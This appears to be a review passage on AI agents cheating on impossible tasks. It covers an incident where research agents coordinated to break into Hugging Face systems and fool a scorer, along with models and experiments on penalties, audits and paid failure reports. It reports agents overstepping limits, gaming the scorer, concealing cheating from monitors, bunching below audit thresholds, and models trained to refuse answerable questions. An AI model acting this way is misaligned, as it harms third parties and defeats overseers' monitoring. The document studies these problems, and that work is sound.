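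Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but they put more emphasis on the scorer. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, while only 21 mentioned helping the group. The investigators also think the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone.

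An experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) supports the idea that communication between agents is easy to start. A single line telling agents that a shared message board existed was enough to get them coordinating on it, but this did not lead to anything like the July attack. None of the 233 agents that held an access key opened the board, so no agent passed a key to another.

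### What the investigators could not check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the report. They could not run the research model themselves, and the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards worked. The investigation therefore does not independently confirm OpenAI's explanations based on training and safeguards.

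The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, though that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The figure of 97 out of 100 comes from this kind of analysis, and they did not have time to check it carefully.

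Another limitation is that OpenAI selected the transcripts because the agents had used the message board or shown signs of involvement in the attack. The transcripts are good evidence of what participants did, but they can't show why most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined. Many of those agents may not have found the board.

### Costs that fell on others

The basic condition counts only costs that the person or agent deciding has to bear. Harm to others can be added as H, with a weight w for how much the agent cares about it:

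(q − p)R > c + dF + wH

Harm to others does not affect the agent's decision if w is zero, however large the harm, and counts as much as harm to the agent itself if w is one.

The attack took an enormous amount of work, but OpenAI paid for the computing. An agent had no use for leftover budget after submitting an answer, so the main drawback of more effort was the risk of running out before it submitted. This put c closer to zero for the agents than for a match-fixer, who has to find the money for a bribe, or for the farmers in Colorado, who had to drive out to the rain gauges.

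The expected penalty seems to have been just as small. The agents focused heavily on the risk that the scorer would reject their answers, but that risk lowers q, the chance that cheating works, rather than adding a separate penalty. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide from people. OpenAI later shut down the research model and locked it away, which might count as a penalty, but there is little sign that the agents considered this possibility.

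Hugging Face bore much of the harm. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used the login credentials of people uninvolved in the test. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences. This figure is a poor guide to H because it was a request for a remedy, not an estimate of the damage.

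A few agents declined to join the attack because they considered it unethical. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system. But most agents that noticed the attack was outside their task carried on, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

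### Did the agents weigh their chances?

With c, dF and w all close to zero, the condition predicts that an agent will try almost anything that might raise its score. The incident fits this prediction, but so would nearly any case of persistent cheating, so the fit is only weak support for the condition. The reward, R, is also hard to identify, because the agents presumably gained nothing by passing, as in the laboratory experiments.

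More specific evidence suggests that some agents weighed their chances. They held back the flags they had generated because they expected the judge to reject them. One agent planned to interfere with the scoring program, but dropped the plan after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its submission. OpenAI points out that all the work on fooling the scorer brought "no improvement on evaluation score", but an agent can weigh costs and benefits sensibly and still be wrong about the rules.

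The condition explains much less well why agents sacrificed themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their attempt, so that the others could learn from the result. One of them still had a very large budget and hesitated, but agreed after other agents pressed it. It reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero" because it had seen its flag. That explains why it had little to lose, but not why it acted at all, since it also had nothing to gain.

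The investigators didn't notice any free-riding, but this is only weak evidence that the agents weren't self-interested. If 1,200 self-interested agents would all benefit from the same cheat, each should prefer to let the others find it. But free-riding saves effort, and effort was almost no burden to these agents, so even a self-interested agent had little reason to hold back from the ordinary work.

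Habit is a simpler explanation for much of this. A model that has often earned rewards by probing its surroundings and working with other agents may keep doing both when they no longer help it. The investigators found that agents often had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would improve their scores. Many took up whatever work was under way on the board without much thought. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead, although nothing about its chances of passing had changed.

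The best evidence for habit comes from OpenAI's later experiments. When OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software from its products, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold in some tests. The tasks were no easier, and a pass was presumably worth as much as before. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and the software may also have made break-ins harder. Still, the results resemble those of the laboratory experiments in which one added sentence greatly reduced cheating.

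*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) recreated part of the incident with an impossible hacking task and security flaws that the agents could use to escape. Agents attacked systems outside the task at very high rates and rarely raised ethical objections. When the researchers asked them to reflect afterwards, the agents recognised that they had cheated and that it was wrong. They may have acted out of habit, before making any judgement, but their behaviour would look the same if they had assessed their chances and given no weight to the harm.

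So many agents probably joined the attack more out of habit than calculation, although calculation explains more about how they treated the scorer. Incentives may have produced the habits, since training had rewarded some of the same behaviour. OpenAI's evidence for that link is a set of examples and rising trends, which do not show how much of the behaviour in July came from rewarded cheating. If the link is real, correcting the agents' mistaken belief about the judge would have stopped them looking for a way past it, but they would still have had the habit when they next faced an impossible task. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

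## Penalties, audits and payment for admitting failure

On an impossible task, cheating is usually the only way an agent can earn its reward. Developers can change this by penalising the cheating they detect, ensuring that cheating earns nothing, or rewarding agents for reporting that a task cannot be solved. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) compares all three in a mathematical model of training. In the model, a penalty restores honest work on tasks the agent expects to solve, but can lead it to hide its cheating on the others.

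### Four actions and what they pay

An agent in the model can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that the developer's monitor is less likely to detect, or report that the task cannot be solved. Completing a task earns a reward of 1. The agent may not know whether a task is solvable. It assigns probability p to honest work succeeding and 1 − p to the task being unsolvable.

Working honestly costs the agent e on a solvable task and nothing on an unsolvable one, where it gives up. Cheating costs c, and concealing it costs a further h. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with a lower probability, d₂. A report earns r, but the developer checks a fraction a of reports and pays nothing for those it finds to be false.

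| Action | No correction | Penalty for detected cheating | Cheating earns nothing | Penalty and paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | p(1 − e) | p(1 − e) | p(1 − e) | p(1 − e) |
| Open cheating | 1 − c | 1 − d₁ − c | −c | 1 − d₁ − c |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − c − h | 1 − d₂ − c − h | −c − h | 1 − d₂ − c − h |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | r(1 − ap) |

The only penalty here is losing the reward. Training gradually makes the action with the highest reward more common, as natural selection does with successful traits.

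### What a penalty does

Hochberg's example sets the cost of honest work at 0.05, of cheating at 0.01 and of concealment at 0.02. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. Without any correction, open cheating pays 0.99 and honest work pays at most 0.95, so the agent cheats even on tasks it could easily solve. With the penalty, the payoffs are:

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Honest work | Open cheating | Concealed cheating |
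|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Concealed cheating pays more than open cheating whenever d₁ − d₂ > h, meaning that concealment costs less than the penalty it avoids. Honest work pays more than concealed cheating when:

p > (1 − d₂ − c − h) / (1 − e)

In the example, this threshold is 0.87/0.95, so the penalty restores honest work only when the agent is at least about 92% sure of success. On impossible tasks, the penalty stops concealed cheating only if the monitor catches more than 97% of it.

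In the example, 30% of tasks are unsolvable, and the agent still cheats on all of them at the end of training. By then the monitor flags only 3% of attempts, down from 29% when the penalty began, so the developer could easily think that the penalty had worked. Hochberg suggests running a second monitor that isn't used in training. If it caught 60% of concealed cheating, it would flag 18% of attempts, and the gap between the two monitors' rates would reveal the problem.

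An agent that cannot tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones treats them all alike. If 30% are unsolvable, it gives every task a 70% chance of being solvable and chooses concealment over honest work on all of them. If only 5% are unsolvable, it works honestly on every task. Removing unsolvable tasks from training could therefore also prevent cheating on solvable ones, as long as fewer than about 8% of the remaining tasks were unsolvable.

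These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed numbers. If the monitor caught 60% of concealed cheating instead of 10%, the expected return from concealment would be 0.37, and the agent would work honestly on any task with a chance of success above 39%. But if the deduction for honest work were more than 0.13, the original monitor would not deter concealed cheating even on tasks the agent was certain to solve.

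### How well the evidence fits

Hochberg's result comes from a model, and nobody has measured these costs and probabilities in language model training. Hochberg chose the figures as illustrations and acknowledges that it "remains untested" whether the payoff conditions apply there.

Some experiments fit the model's general prediction that the monitor's accuracy matters. In one that Hochberg cites, researchers penalised language models for responses that a lie detector flagged. The models deceived in over 85% of responses when the detector was less accurate, but answered honestly when it was more accurate. In another experiment, penalising cheating that was easy to detect stopped it altogether.

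Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which rewarded coding models for passing a visible test and penalised them when detectors found signs of deception in their internal activity. A large gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests can indicate cheating. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. Penalties seem to have helped in those runs. However, the data do not include the agents' beliefs about their tasks, so they cannot test the 92% threshold or any similar one.

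According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the training rewards unchanged for attempts that its misalignment monitors flag, to avoid the risk of teaching concealment. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes plans to use more reward models that "discourage unsafe or misaligned behavior during training". If those lower the reward for detected cheating, they impose a penalty of the kind in the model.

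### Larger fines or more frequent audits

A developer with a weak monitor could try to compensate by adding a fine to the loss of the reward. In Hochberg's example, the fine would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward to stop concealed cheating on impossible tasks. If the monitor also wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, the fine would have to exceed 17.4 times the reward, because giving up could then be fined too.

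In Becker's model of crime, such a trade makes no difference to a risk-neutral offender, because only the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine matters. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this prediction in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) by training Qwen3-1.7B, an AI model with 1.7 billion parameters, to answer ordinary user requests. A reward model built from the same base model scored the answers, but it judged quality imperfectly, so the model being trained could earn higher scores without giving better answers.

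An audit replaced that score with the average score from two much larger reward models, which was used as the measure of true quality. If the first reward model had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance, the audit also imposed a fine. Wang and colleagues varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product at 1. They trained each version in three runs of 600 steps and had two AI judges compare the final model's answers with its answers from before this training.

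| Share of answers audited | Fine per unit of excess score | Final model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). Under Becker's prediction, the three audited versions would have done equally well. Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and quadrupling the rate after that added less than a point.

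Part of the reason may be that when a fine is rare and very large, the few answers that receive it dominate the training update. The most negative weight on any answer was −28.7 at an audit rate of 2% and −7.5 at a rate of 20%. GRPO, which Wang and colleagues did not use, would limit any weight to about 2.6 in their groups of eight. A fine of 50 could then have little more effect than a fine of 5, so larger fines should be an even poorer substitute for more frequent audits.

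The experiment is an imperfect test of Becker because his prediction is about deterrence, while the win rate measures quality. The rare, severe audits deterred some exploitation, although the answers hardly improved. Without audits, 41% of the gain in the first reward model's score had no matching gain in true quality. With 2% audits, the figure was 20%.

More frequent audits also give a model more accurate scores to learn from, even without fines. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing 5% of answers without fining any. The win rate was 68.0%, so better scores explain about a third of the gain at that audit rate. They did not repeat the test at 20%. The experiment also didn't include agents with impossible tasks, and it is uncertain whether the result would carry over to them or to larger models.

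### Audits that an agent can predict

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, auditing the most suspicious answers had no clear advantage per audit over auditing at random. They audited an answer whenever the usual reward model rated it much higher than a reward model from a different family did. These targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%, but the threshold, which they had set to catch 5% of answers, ended up catching 8.2%. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.26 percentage points with targeted audits and 0.28 with random ones.

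If audits are triggered at a fixed threshold, a model can also learn to stay just below it. Economists look for tax evasion by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a point where the rules become stricter, a pattern they call bunching. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, which includes zero, so this is only a first sign that the model had learned where the threshold was.

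According to *Blindfold* (2026), Gans and Holden's *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026) shows that random oversight, such as audits, deters a payoff-maximising agent only if the agent cannot learn about the oversight before it acts.

Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1, and a developer checks a random 20% of attempts. If a check finds cheating, the developer withholds the reward and subtracts a penalty of 5. An agent that can't predict the checks expects to earn 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, each time it cheats. An agent that can predict them cheats only on the unchecked 80%, earning 1 each time and never being penalized, so raising the penalty to 500 wouldn't deter it.

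### Removing the reward

If cheating earns no reward, concealing it has no advantage. In the example, open cheating now yields −0.01 and concealed cheating −0.03, while honest work never yields less than zero. This holds no matter how weak the monitor is. Indemnity protects a fire insurer in much the same way, because an owner who gains nothing from a fire has no reason to hide how it started.

The developer has to find and repair whatever let the agent cheat. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training in which models copied solutions left in their working environments. The developers removed those solutions and the project histories that revealed the fixes, and protected the test files from changes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that similar repairs were not enough on their own, because models may find other shortcuts as they improve, so the developers also penalized attempts that matched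 high-risk patterns. Hochberg notes that if developers repair only the flaws their monitors reveal, the remaining ways to cheat will be the ones the monitors miss.

Removing the reward also gives the agent little reason to stop trying on impossible tasks, because it now earns nothing on them whatever it does. Cheating is worse than giving up by only 0.01. At the learning speed in Hochberg's example, the ratio of open cheating to giving up would take about 92 units of training time to halve, whereas under the penalty, concealed cheating overtakes open cheating in five units. An agent might therefore keep making useless attempts for a long time, which matters if the attempts harm other people, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

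*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that released models also keep cheating after a reward disappears. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and a record of their teammates' work. When the record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 96% of the agents copied it. When the record also noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. These experiments involved no training, so they don't test whether cheating would eventually have died out.

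### Paying for reports

Paying an agent to report impossible tasks gives it a better option when it faces one. If the task is unsolvable, a report earns r. If the task is solvable, the developer discovers this with probability a and pays nothing; otherwise the report still earns r. If p is the probability that the task is solvable, the expected payment is r(1 − ap).

When the developer relies on a penalty, the payment for admitting failure has to be more than the agent could get from concealed cheating. That amount is 0.87 in the example, so a payment of 0.8 would have no effect. Better monitoring lowers the threshold. Three independent monitors that each caught 10% of concealed cheating would together catch 27%, and a payment just above 0.70 would then be enough.

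A payment that large tempts the agent to report failure on solvable tasks. If r equals 1 and the developer checks no reports, each report earns as much as a completed task and takes no effort, so the agent would report failure on every task. The developer can check some reports, as insurers check some claims, but it is hard to know how many to check. The table shows the agent's best action for different chances that honest work succeeds.

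| Share of reports checked | Works honestly | Conceals cheating | Reports the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never | always |
| 10% | above 95% | never | below 95% |
| 14% | above 92% | never | below 92% |
| 20% | above 92% | 65% to 92% | below 65% |
| 50% | above 92% | 26% to 92% | below 26% |
| 100% | above 92% | 13% to 92% | below 13% |

Checking more reports can bring concealed cheating back. The model treats an honest mistake like a false report, so if the developer checks everything, an agent that reports a task with a 50% chance of being solvable loses the payment half the time, and concealed cheating becomes the safer choice. The best checking rate in this example is about 14%, but that rate depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer cannot learn from the monitor's flags.

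Even at 14%, the agent reports tasks that it has a 90% chance of solving. A developer who lowered the payment to 0.88 could do without checks, but the agent would still report every task that it had less than about a 93% chance of solving.

Combining the payment with repairs looks much more promising. If cheating earns nothing, any positive payment beats it on an impossible task. With a payment of 0.1 and no checks, the agent in the example would work honestly whenever its chance of success was above about 11%. It would also have a clearer reason to stop cheating, since admitting failure on an impossible task would earn 0.11 more than cheating openly. These figures assume that the developer has repaired every flaw. If one flaw still earned as much as before, the agent would go back to using it on most hard tasks.

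The order in which a developer introduces the penalty and the payment may also matter. Hochberg simulated training with very small neural networks that used the same weights for every task. The networks could tell which tasks were solvable, and a correct report earned the full reward. When the penalty and the payment began together, 50 of 100 networks were still concealing their cheating on unsolvable tasks after 8,000 updates. With Adam, a common method of adjusting a network's weights, all 50 networks were. When the payment began before the penalty, 98 of 100 ended up reporting.

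A possible explanation is that most tasks were solvable, and reporting a solvable task earned less reward than doing it honestly. Training on these tasks made the networks less likely to report any task, including the impossible ones. Concealed cheating was already established by the time reporting might have spread. Of 100 networks with separate weights for solvable and unsolvable tasks, only four were still concealing their cheating.

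### Giving up on tasks that an agent could do

Wang and colleagues accidentally trained models to avoid answering questions. One of their reward models, built on Llama 3.2, gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent than to ones that gave facts. Models trained with it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. After this training, the share of simple factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for a Qwen model and from 21% to 98% for a Llama model.

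Many of these were questions the models had been able to answer. The Qwen model's share of correct answers fell from 41% to 21%, and the Llama model's from 35% to 2%. But when Wang and colleagues asked about books, laws and companies that did not exist, the Qwen model invented details 17% of the time after training, down from 83%, and the Llama model 30% of the time, down from 95%. Nobody checked whether a non-answer was justified, so the results resemble the first row of the table more than a payment scheme with checks.

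Letting agents declare failure can make them lose tasks even when they get no reward for it. *Harness as a Language* (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where they could end a task by declaring that it had failed. It estimates that about 1% of tasks were lost because agents wrote programs that triggered this exit before doing any substantial work. Declaring failure earned them nothing, so this looks like careless programming and is little evidence of how often agents would give up for money or reward.

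### Has anyone tried paying?

No published trial appears to have rewarded language-model agents for reporting unsolvable tasks and measured whether they cheated less. OpenAI comes closest, with its August 2026 plan to expand its use of graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely. It gave no results, and did not say how large the rewards were or how it checked that a task was broken. Hochberg's model suggests that the size of the reward and the reliability of the check both matter a great deal.

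Some agents report a problem even when they aren't rewarded for it. In Vaid's experiments, where agents could report the faulty test, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 84 cases in which it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. This doesn't show that the habit would persist through training in which cheating was rewarded and reporting wasn't.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna usually cheated in the same situation, and its behaviour seemed to depend on what it had been told about which code would be accepted. With no teammate's work to copy, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases when it worked alone and the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a team whose instructions left out that sentence, it cheated in 4 of 68. The difference between Luna and Claude probably comes from their training, but the experiments cannot show whether Anthropic had rewarded Claude for reporting broken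 tasks.
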